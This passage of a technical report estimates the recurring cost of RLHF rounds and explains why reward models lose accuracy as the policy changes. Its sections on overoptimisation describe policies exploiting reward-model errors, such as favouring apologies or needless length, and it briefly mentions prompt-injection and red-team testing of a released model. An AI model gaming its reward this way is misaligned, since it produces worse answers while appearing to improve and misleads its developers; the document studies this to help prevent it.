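Generation takes a much smaller share of the time in some runs. In the first RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, it took 37% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 23% for the 30-billion-parameter one. In the second stage it took 81% and 87%, and each step lasted seven to nine times as long, probably because the answers were longer. Answers in RLHF for everyday chat are a few hundred words long, so faster generation may save less time there than in the reasoning runs behind the headline figures.

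Much of the waste comes from chips sitting idle until the slowest answer is finished. In a synchronous system, the chips generate a whole batch of answers before they rearrange the model's weights for training, update the policy and switch back to generating, as *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes. If 63 answers take one minute and the 64th takes five, most of the system's capacity goes unused for four minutes.

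Asynchronous systems keep generating answers during training, and many run generation and training on separate chips. The setup in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) uses 24 GPUs for generation and 8 for training, and the one in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses 16 and 8. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system that starts a new answer whenever one finishes and interrupts generation only to load the latest weights.

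As a result, some answers come from a slightly outdated policy. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used this kind of training in all RL stages, and a single answer could contain tokens from different versions of the policy. To limit the harm from outdated answers, the ROLL Flash system, described in *Part II* (2025), caps how many versions the policy can advance between starting an answer and learning from it. DeepSeek-V3.2's training ignores below-average answers if the policy has changed too much since generating them. These answers are usually a few training steps out of date, while a stored comparison from the previous round is a whole training run out of date.

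Lu (2025) avoids the problem in *Periodic Asynchrony* by generating all of an iteration's answers with the same version of the policy while training on those already finished. Throughput roughly doubled on NPUs, a type of AI chip, and rose up to threefold on GPUs, with comparable accuracy. If the work stays the same, doubling throughput on the same chips means at least half their capacity was previously wasted. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that a set of improvements made their RL training four times as fast.

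A developer can't count on repeating these savings every round. DeepSeek already used asynchronous training for nearly all its RL tasks by the time of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *ReFlow* still finds idle time in such systems, so some improvement is possible.

### Published computing figures

In 2024, post-training could be a very small part of the cost of training a model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training out of 2.788 million, or 0.2%, which came to $10,000 at the report's price of $2 an hour. A year later, DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training budget exceeded 10% of its pretraining cost. If its pretraining used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3's (2.66 million), its post-training used at least 266,000, more than 50 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's.

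DeepSeek-V3.2's developers combined reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences in one RL stage. The budget therefore has no separate figure for preferences, and the increase does not mean that RLHF became 50 times as expensive. The developers also trained specialist models in six fields, including mathematics and programming, and used them to produce training data for the final model.

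*CantoneseLLM v2* reports 1,697 GPU-hours for RL on verifiable rewards, or 2,472 including failed attempts, and 327 for continued pretraining, SFT and preference optimisation combined. Preference optimisation therefore took at most 327 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the time spent on RL with verifiable rewards. These are small models, though, and full RLHF with a reward model would use more computing.

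There is no standard split of compute between stages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, lists about 17,205 GPU-hours for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for the released reinforcement learning run. These figures exclude tests, discarded runs and retries.

At the other extreme, Reflection, a developer of open models, trained Beam for coding, reasoning and agent work with four weeks of RL on about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the run generated more than 100 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task. If every chip ran throughout, it took 7.1 million GPU-hours, about two and a half times as many as all of DeepSeek-V3's training, and on much faster chips.

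| Source | Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | All post-training | 5,000 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Continued pretraining, SFT and preference optimisation | 327 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | RL on verifiable rewards | 1,697 (2,472 with failed attempts) |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | SFT | 17,205 |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | Released RL run | 763 |
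| Ettinger and colleagues | 21 extra days of RL for Olmo 3.1 | 113,000 (calculated) |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | RL | Up to 7.1 million (calculated) |

The chips differ between rows, so the hours are only roughly comparable.

Model size strongly affects the compute needed for retraining. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) measured one RL step at 0.573 NPU-hours for a model with 30 billion parameters and 426.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which has more than 20 times as many parameters but took about 745 times as much compute. Differences in batch size or answer length may explain part of that increase, but a budget based on a small model can still be far too low for a large one. For debugging, the paper proposes removing most of the large model's experts, which are specialised subnetworks. A step on the reduced model took 12.8 NPU-hours, so engineers can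 look for faults before they reserve the full system.

### Failed runs and repeated experiments

The Allen Institute for AI published an unusually detailed cost breakdown for its open model, Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 56 days on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model using a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. The four runs used about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000, and three of them were needed only to find a good learning rate.

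Running DPO with a full set of learning rates took 18 hours, but an unstable cluster spread the work over several days. RL took about five days, with at least one lost to similar problems. After the first release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1. At the same price per GPU-hour, that cost about $226,000, or 8% of the original $2.75 million, but it took more than twice as long as all of the original post-training. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says the burden is more in time than in computing.

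Developing a new training recipe costs far more than applying one. According to Lambert, developing Tülu 3 took thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models before the final version was chosen. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. By these estimates, for each dollar the three companies spent on final runs, they spent roughly $3 to $9 on other research computing, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

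Those multiples are probably too high for a routine RLHF round, because the developer already has a recipe and only the data has changed. They are more relevant when the developer replaces the base model. Ettinger and colleagues had to search for good settings for each base model because, in their view, post-training theory is still poorly developed. Epoch AI, the research institute that published Denain and Wu's analysis, notes that larger and newer models make post-training experiments especially expensive.

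### Testing a release

Regression tests check whether the new model can still do what the old one did. An average score can hide losses. Suppose the old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 840. The new model may have gained 40 correct answers and lost none, or gained 100 and lost 60. In the second case, the 60 are negative flips, which are questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

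Finding negative flips, where the updated model fails a question the old one answered correctly, takes repeated tests because a language model's answers vary between attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, testing it twice will produce an apparent negative flip a quarter of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. *Phantom Gains* (2026) samples each model many times to measure how many changes appear by chance. One experimental condition required 128 answers to each of 1,163 problems from each of four checkpoints, or about 600,000 answers. Generating them cost more than the training, which took only about 270 steps.

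A release test can use fewer samples if the developer only wants to catch large declines in performance. Testing reasoning models is still expensive because they write long answers to benchmark questions. Ettinger and colleagues found that evaluating checkpoints took a larger share of computing in post-training than in pretraining.

Some qualities require human side-by-side ratings, in which a person compares answers from two models without knowing which is which. The work is the same as for a training comparison, so the price per rating should be similar. A developer needs about 2,400 independent ratings to measure a win rate near 50% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. At the prices assumed earlier, these cost $7,200 from general raters or $216,000 from doctors or lawyers. Halving the margin of error to one point would quadruple both sums.

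With few ratings, a developer can easily mistake chance for improvement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares DeepSeek's model with a Google model on Chinese writing tasks. On 527 reports, the judgements split 350 to 162 with 15 ties, a clear difference. On 51 news reports, they split 27 to 22 with two ties. The winner took 55% of the decided cases, but the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the result doesn't show which model writes better news reports.

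Public votes are a cheaper substitute. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 compared a new version with its predecessor using scores from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two models, and the scores were close. DeepSeek had released an experimental version in September 2025, and the scores came from November, so such scores can arrive too late to stop a bad release. With an A/B test, which gives some users the old model and others the new one, the developer can choose the timing, as Meta did with its seven-day tests.

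Safety tests add specialist work. Before releasing Beam, Reflection tested for dangerous capabilities in biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also tested child safety and resistance to prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack the model. Two outside companies, Gray Swan and Irregular, ran further tests, and people inside and outside Reflection red-teamed the model, trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The safety chapter of the *Beam Model Technical Report* is about 40 pages long.

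The developer can reuse the questions and tools from such tests for a later update, but not all of the results. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Another round of preference training could change either figure, so the developer has to measure both again. There is less reason to repeat expert tests of weapons knowledge if the round teaches no new facts, but training that makes a model more compliant can also make it more likely to use dangerous knowledge it already has. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the automated tests every time and bring back the experts when the scores change.

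Automated testing adds to the cost of an update. In an automated audit, one model puts another through simulated conversations and a third judges the transcripts. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) estimates that judging all its transcripts again with two recent commercial models cost $9,000 to $17,000, not including the cost of the conversations themselves. A routine release check might need fewer transcripts, since this research project had many experimental conditions.

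### Costs for customers

Companies that build products on a language model write prompts and software that depend on its behavior, such as how it formats a list or how readily it answers a medical question. A change in this behavior can break a product even if the new model has higher benchmark scores. If a company has 500 test cases and an employee needs two minutes to check each one, checking one update takes about 17 hours. Checking five updates takes about 83 hours, plus the time to rewrite any prompts that no longer work.

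Developers can postpone this work for customers by offering pinned versions, which stay unchanged until a retirement date. Developers then have to keep enough GPUs running to serve each version. If an old model needs 16 GPUs, keeping them available at $2 per GPU per hour costs about $280,000 a year, however few customers use the model. Engineers also have to maintain the software that runs it.

When a round of fine-tuning corrects unsafe behaviour, customers who have pinned an older version don't receive the correction until they switch. Retiring the old version early spreads the correction faster but gives customers less time to test the new one. A developer could vary the notice period, giving short notice when an update fixes a dangerous fault and long notice when it only changes style.

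### A ledger for one round

The following ledger is for one hypothetical RLHF round with a 70-billion-parameter policy. It assumes 36,000 usable comparisons from general raters at $3.75 each and 4,000 from doctors or lawyers at $112.50 each, the prices from the previous section. It also assumes that computing costs $2 per GPU-hour.

For policy training, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a model of this size, assuming 10,000 steps of 45 seconds on 64 GPUs, or 8,000 GPU-hours. One run costs $9,600 at the book's price of $1.20 per GPU-hour for spare capacity, which the cloud provider can withdraw at any time. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs $16,000. These figures are illustrative. The ledger allows for four runs each of the reward model and the policy, to try different settings.

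Automated testing includes generating 600,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and chips run well below their peak speed during generation. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5–20% of peak speed during RL in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 5%, generating the answers takes about 470 GPU-hours and costs roughly $1,000. An automated audit adds an assumed $15,000.

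| Line | Assumptions | Cost | Cost with a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 40,000 usable | $585,000 | Same |
| Reward model | 4 runs | $200 | $2,000 |
| Policy training | 4 runs | $64,000 | $640,000 |
| Automated tests | 600,000 answers and an audit | $16,000 | $25,000 |
| Side-by-side ratings | 2,400 general, 2,400 expert | $223,000 | Same |
| Red-teaming and expert safety tests | 20 people, 10 days, $1,000 a day | $200,000 | Same |
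| Staff | 15 people, 2 months, $30,000 a month each | $900,000 | Same |
| Total | | About $2 million | About $2.6 million |

Computing makes up only about 3% of the $2 million, but 25% of the total for the larger model. The larger model's figures assume that computing costs rise in proportion to model size, which may be too optimistic given the jump in cost per step for DeepSeek-V3.2. A more capable model may also need more expert testing.

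The staff cost is the least certain line in the ledger. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimate that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of models such as GPT-4, hardware for 47–67% and energy for the rest. Staff make up 45% of the ledger, within that range, but the comparison is loose because the study covered whole models, from the first experiments to publication, and had no separate line for human data.

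Computing would still cost less than the comparisons at a much higher chip price. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a cloud price of $14.208 an hour for NVIDIA's B200, about seven times the ledger's price. At that price, the same number of hours would cost about $460,000, and a run would need fewer hours because the B200 is faster than the chips in the ledger.

Computing would dominate the budget if a developer repeated a large training run on verifiable rewards with every update. Beam's 7.1 million GPU-hours would cost $14 million at $2 an hour, seven times the total for the hypothetical round, and GB300 chips normally cost more than $2 an hour. A developer can avoid most of that expense by keeping the existing reasoning training and renewing only the preference training, provided the new round doesn't damage the model's reasoning.

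Every one of these costs recurs with each round, although some get cheaper with practice. Engineers can reuse training code and test questions, and a second round needs fewer trial runs if the base model stays the same. If these savings halved staff costs and cut the training runs from four to two, a repeat round would cost about $1.5 million. Five rounds in a year would then cost about $7.5 million, nearly three times as much as one round with a model ten times the size.

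## Why does a reward model fail when the model it scores changes?

Distribution shift makes a reward model less accurate as the policy changes, even if the reward model itself stays the same. How often a developer has to pay for new comparisons depends partly on how quickly accuracy falls and whether a cheaper method can slow the decline.

### How rare mistakes become common

Suppose the policy mostly answered in a few plain paragraphs when the developer collected the comparisons. The reward model learns from thousands of pairs of such answers and gets fairly good at ranking them. But it learns from only a handful of answers with, for example, a long apology at the start, so its scores for those depend on patterns from other kinds of text. Some of these scores are too low and others too high.

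Policy training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they score high because they are good or because the reward model is wrong. After many steps, the policy may mostly write answers that the old preference data hardly covered, so the reward model's rare mistakes become frequent. The score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called overoptimisation.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) illustrates this with a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, uses length as its example. A reward model may learn that people prefer longer answers, and the policy then writes unnecessarily long ones. Such a pattern can predict preferences well among the old answers, where length may go with thoroughness, but be useless for judging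 the new ones.

### The formula for distribution shift

The reward model's expected error on the new policy's answers equals its error on the old policy's answers, weighted by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce each one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{error}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{P_{\text{old}}} \times \text{error}\right]$$

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this standard identity to reward models. A comparison contains two separately generated answers, so its weight is the product of two ratios:

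$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write each of the two answers, an error on that pair counts nine times as much as before. The identity requires that the old policy could have written anything the new one writes. Language models meet this condition because they give every possible text some probability, but that probability can be so small that the training data contains no examples of the text.

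Suppose that 99% of the old comparisons are of a common kind, which the reward model gets right 90% of the time. The other 1% are of a rare kind, which it gets right only half the time. Training then makes the rare kind 60% of what the policy produces.

| Kind | Share of old data | Share after training | Weight | Error rate | Adds to old error | Adds to new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99% | 40% | 0.4 | 10% | 9.9 points | 4 points |
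| Rare | 1% | 60% | 60 | 50% | 0.5 points | 30 points |
| Total | | | | | 10.4% | 34% |

Accuracy falls from 89.6% to 66%, although the reward model is unchanged.

The developer would not have noticed the problem by testing the reward model on held-out comparisons from the old policy. A test set of 1,000 contains about ten comparisons of the rare kind. A reward model that got all ten right would score 90.1% overall instead of 89.6%, but chance alone moves the result by about one point.

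Collecting more comparisons from the old policy may not solve the problem. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model normally can't represent human preferences exactly, so even with unlimited data, training only finds the best approximation for the answers in that data. Similarly, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve won't follow the curve elsewhere, however many points from that stretch are used. They demonstrated the effect with a very small reward model in a two-dimensional toy problem. The model's accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

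### Measuring overoptimisation

Finding out how far a policy can safely move requires measuring its true quality repeatedly during training, which is expensive with human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead simulated the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then trained policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

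The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty, which has the same symbol.) The peak is where the slope, α − β log d − β, equals zero:

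$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With illustrative values of 0.5 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain peaks at 0.9, when d is about 4.5 (a KL divergence of about 20). If training continues to 7.4 times that divergence, the policy is no better than when it started.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gain from 0.9 to 1.5. Gao and colleagues also tried policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

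More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though less consistently than larger reward models did. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training once on 8,000 distinct comparisons did.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to answers outside the reward model's training data, where its score no longer tracks quality. Random error alone wouldn't explain the fall. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting answers by proxy score still improves true quality on average, only more slowly than the score suggests. When noise and quality vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality 1 point above average. Buying more labels on old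 answers reduces noise, but the developer needs labels on the new answers the policy produces to correct their scores.

DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

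### What the simulation leaves out

The gold model itself only approximates human judgement. In one of the paper's examples, the policy answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a small proxy picks the best answer. With 10 answers to choose from, it picks "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picks a confused sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, which is ordinary overoptimisation. With 30,000, it picks a description of a pothole, which the gold model scores at 0.55, above the sponge, although most people would surely choose the sponge.

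Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture a mismatch between labels and what people want. Their proxy reward models may also share errors with the gold model, since all of them are GPT-3 networks, and their labels had no random noise. The curve's rise and fall is therefore more reliable than the exact position of its peak, which a developer would have to measure for its own model and labellers.

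### What more data and more rounds could buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons, M. They conclude that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is much larger than log M, the data can't support the extra movement and the policy risks overoptimisation. If K is smaller, some of the data goes to waste.

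M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, so a policy using them can do no better than pick the best of those answers. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of m answers is at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average, which is where the logarithm comes from. This limit is about 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand answers and 5.3 for a million.

Collecting more comparisons of old answers is therefore a poor investment. If a developer spends another $150,000 to go from 40,000 general comparisons to 80,000, the KL divergence the data can support rises by only log 2, or about 0.7, and the theoretical gain rises by about 3%.

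To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. The results therefore support slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. Growth was still slow when noise changed about a third of the simulated labels. But the experiments used no human labels, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

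Their theory also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without using what earlier labels revealed. It doesn't cover a developer that improves the policy, samples new answers and labels those. Gao and colleagues made a rough estimate for that case by dividing training into k rounds, each with a new reward model and each covering a distance of d/k. Assuming that distances add up and that α and β stay the same in every round, the total gain is

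$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of renewal. It depends on log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The table uses the same illustrative α and β, with a total d of 8. Its costs are from the earlier ledger, at $2 million for the first round and $1.5 million for each later one.

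| Rounds | Predicted gain | Total cost | Extra cost of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | $2 million | |
| 2 | 1.8 | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 4 | 2.9 | $6.5 million | $3 million |
| 8 | 4.0 | $12.5 million | $6 million |

On these figures, going from four rounds to eight produces the same extra gain as adding a second round, but costs four times as much. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very short rounds because the curve is infinitely steep at zero. The estimate gives a reason to expect diminishing returns, but experiments with several rounds are a better guide to the size of the benefit.

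### Early experiments with fresh comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues directly tested the effect of renewing preference data in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), before RLHF became a standard way of training chatbots. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Their normal method collected comparisons throughout training, at a gradually decreasing rate, and kept updating the reward model. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning.

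This variant performed poorly. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably contained much more evidence that losing a point is bad than that winning one is good.

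The labels in this test came from the game's real score, not from people. Every label was therefore correct for its clips, so human error didn't cause the odd behaviour. For the same reason, the test can't show how much fresh human labels would have helped. An Atari agent starts out playing at random, so its behaviour changes far more during training than that of a language model that can already write.

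*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar test with GPT-2 and human labellers, who chose the best of four texts. In the online version, the labellers kept judging the latest policy's output, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. In the offline version, the labellers judged only the original model's output.

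| Task | Labels in each version | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continue a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarise Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarise news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh comparisons made no clear difference on the style tasks but apparently helped with summaries. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 71% for the Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that the offline model often wrote inaccurate summaries.

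The evidence for summaries is weaker than it looks from these percentages, because results vary between runs and human labels were too expensive to repeat the runs many times. On the Reddit posts, a model trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Random variation of that size could account for much of the online version's lead, although the online version won on both sets of texts.

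One explanation for the difference between tasks is that cheerfulness looks much the same in old and new text, so a reward model that recognises it in the original model's writing can still recognise it after the policy changes. GPT-2 probably already represented cheerfulness well, since earlier work had shown that such models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples. A summary can go wrong in many more ways, for example by attaching a true fact to the wrong person. If training makes a new kind of error common, the reward model won't learn to penalise it from labels on the old summaries.

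How far each policy moved from the original model may also have mattered. Ziegler and colleagues held the style policies at a KL divergence of 6 or 10, but for summaries they fixed the strength of the KL penalty and let the divergence vary. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of this distance from the effect of the task's difficulty. The results suggest that older comparisons may stay useful longer for training tone than for training factual accuracy or the handling of difficult requests. But this extrapolates from a model with 774 million parameters, so a developer today would need to test it.

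Fresh labels did not correct mistakes that the labellers kept making. The best online policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Copying made the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were just checking for copied text because it was quick. The continuous flow of labels made quality control harder, so the team failed to catch this in time. The system was also hard to debug because a fault in any part stopped the whole process. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains, which is essentially the round that developers later adopted.

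### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves on average, but it has no information about which changes are harmful. In the worked example, the rare kind of answer went from 1% to 60% of the output. If the policy changes in no other way, its KL divergence is

$$0.6 \log\frac{0.60}{0.01} + 0.4 \log\frac{0.40}{0.99} \approx 2.1$$

This is well below the 6 and 10 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. A policy could therefore stay within a normal budget and still make a 60-fold change in one kind of answer.

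The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty also shows how small a scoring mistake can cause this. The odds of the rare kind have to rise from 1:99 to 60:40, a factor of about 149. A score advantage multiplies the odds by e raised to the advantage divided by the penalty strength. With a penalty strength of 0.1, an undeserved advantage of 0.1 × ln 149, or 0.5, is enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that advantage is equivalent to a prediction that 62% of labellers would prefer the rare kind. Quadrupling the penalty would raise the necessary advantage to 2, but it would hold back real improvements just as much, including corrections of unsafe answers.

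Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point but didn't change the gold score at any given distance. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty more recently on summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Tuning the penalty's strength improved the gold score, but not as much as retraining the reward model on reweighted old labels. Partway through another run, they kept the old reward model but began measuring the penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. The policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for their full method. The original penalty was apparently limiting the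 policy's improvement while the reward model was still useful. These were single runs, but the 7.9-point gain is larger than the 2.7-point standard deviation they saw across repeated runs of ordinary PPO.

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from near the point where quality peaks. The reward model's score keeps rising past that point, so the developer needs another measure of quality to find it. In a lecture, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in RLHF runs in which training looks healthy while results on other evaluations peak and then decline. Typical signs include wordy, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful.

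*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the answers with the most extreme scores and checking where human and automated judges disagree. Human ratings of each checkpoint are more reliable but cost more. At the earlier prices, collecting 2,400 general ratings for each of ten checkpoints would cost $72,000, almost half as much as 40,000 new comparisons. Early stopping can only recover the best policy that the old reward model produced.

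### Using several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. The models may disagree about unfamiliar answers, and training can then use that disagreement as a sign that the scores may be unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced two cautious ways of combining scores for RLHF, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). One uses the lowest score in the group, and the other subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores.

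Suppose three reward models give an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and give a strange answer 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.5 to 2.0. The ordinary answer ranks higher if the answers are compared by their lowest score (1.9 to 1.0) or by the average minus half the variance (about 2.0 to 1.75). *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cautious combinations like these substantially reduced overoptimisation in experiments, particularly when the labels were noisy.

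An ensemble of reward models can't help if all its members give the same bad answer a high score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several kinds of bad answer that ensembles failed to prevent for this reason. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Both types outperformed a single reward model.

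The statistics of averages explain why diversity matters. If each of m models has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and adding more models can't reduce it by more than half. With a correlation of 0.2, five models reduce it by 64%.

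Training five reward models at about $53 each adds little to the cost of a round. Running them during policy training is harder, because five frozen models with 70 billion parameters each need 700 gigabytes of memory, instead of the 140 that one needs. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less memory, in which the models share most of their network or the developer averages their weights into one model. But models that share a pretrained network are likely to share its errors. Pretraining each model separately makes them more diverse, but for most developers it would cost far more than new labels.

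A developer could at least use an ensemble's disagreements to choose which new answers to send to labellers. When Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017, they generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked about those on which their three reward models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

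## How much does fresh preference data help in practice?

Large developers have repeatedly bought fresh preference comparisons since at least 2022, but most have described the practice without measuring its benefit. Meta is a partial exception. In 2026 it published accuracy figures for reward models of different ages and results from tests on users of a social chat product. A simulation with small models helps separate causes that are hard to tell apart in a live product.

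### Weekly batches

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early, roughly weekly updates to a reward model and policy at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose the better of two replies at each turn. They had made 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness before the weekly updates began. Over about five weeks, they made another 22,000 comparisons using replies from the updated policies. That is about 4,400 a week, which would cost roughly $13,000 at the $3 assumed earlier for a general comparison.

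Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained only on the earlier data. Having more labels could have caused that, so Bai and colleagues also ran a comparison with the amount of data held fixed, which supported the same conclusion. But the later labels may simply have been better, because the pool of crowdworkers changed and probably improved. The weekly data also contained no attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the experiment is evidence only about helpfulness.

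For Llama 2, Meta bought 1.42 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions on them. Before each new round of tuning, it had labellers judge answers from the latest versions because, it said, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's answers change. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more labellers joined and became faster, and 45% of the total arrived in the last three weeks. At the $6 per comparison estimated earlier for this project, the first batch would have cost about $33,000 and the last about $1.5 million.

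Meta kept the same approach for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons, SFT and DPO. After each round, Meta gave several models trained on different data to labellers, who compared answers from two models at a time. As the models improved, Meta also asked for more complex prompts in areas where the models still did badly.

### Near-ties

Labellers for Llama 2 recorded how strongly they preferred the better answer in each pair. Over the 14 weeks, the share of pairs they marked as "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Because the model had improved, labellers more often had to choose between two good answers.

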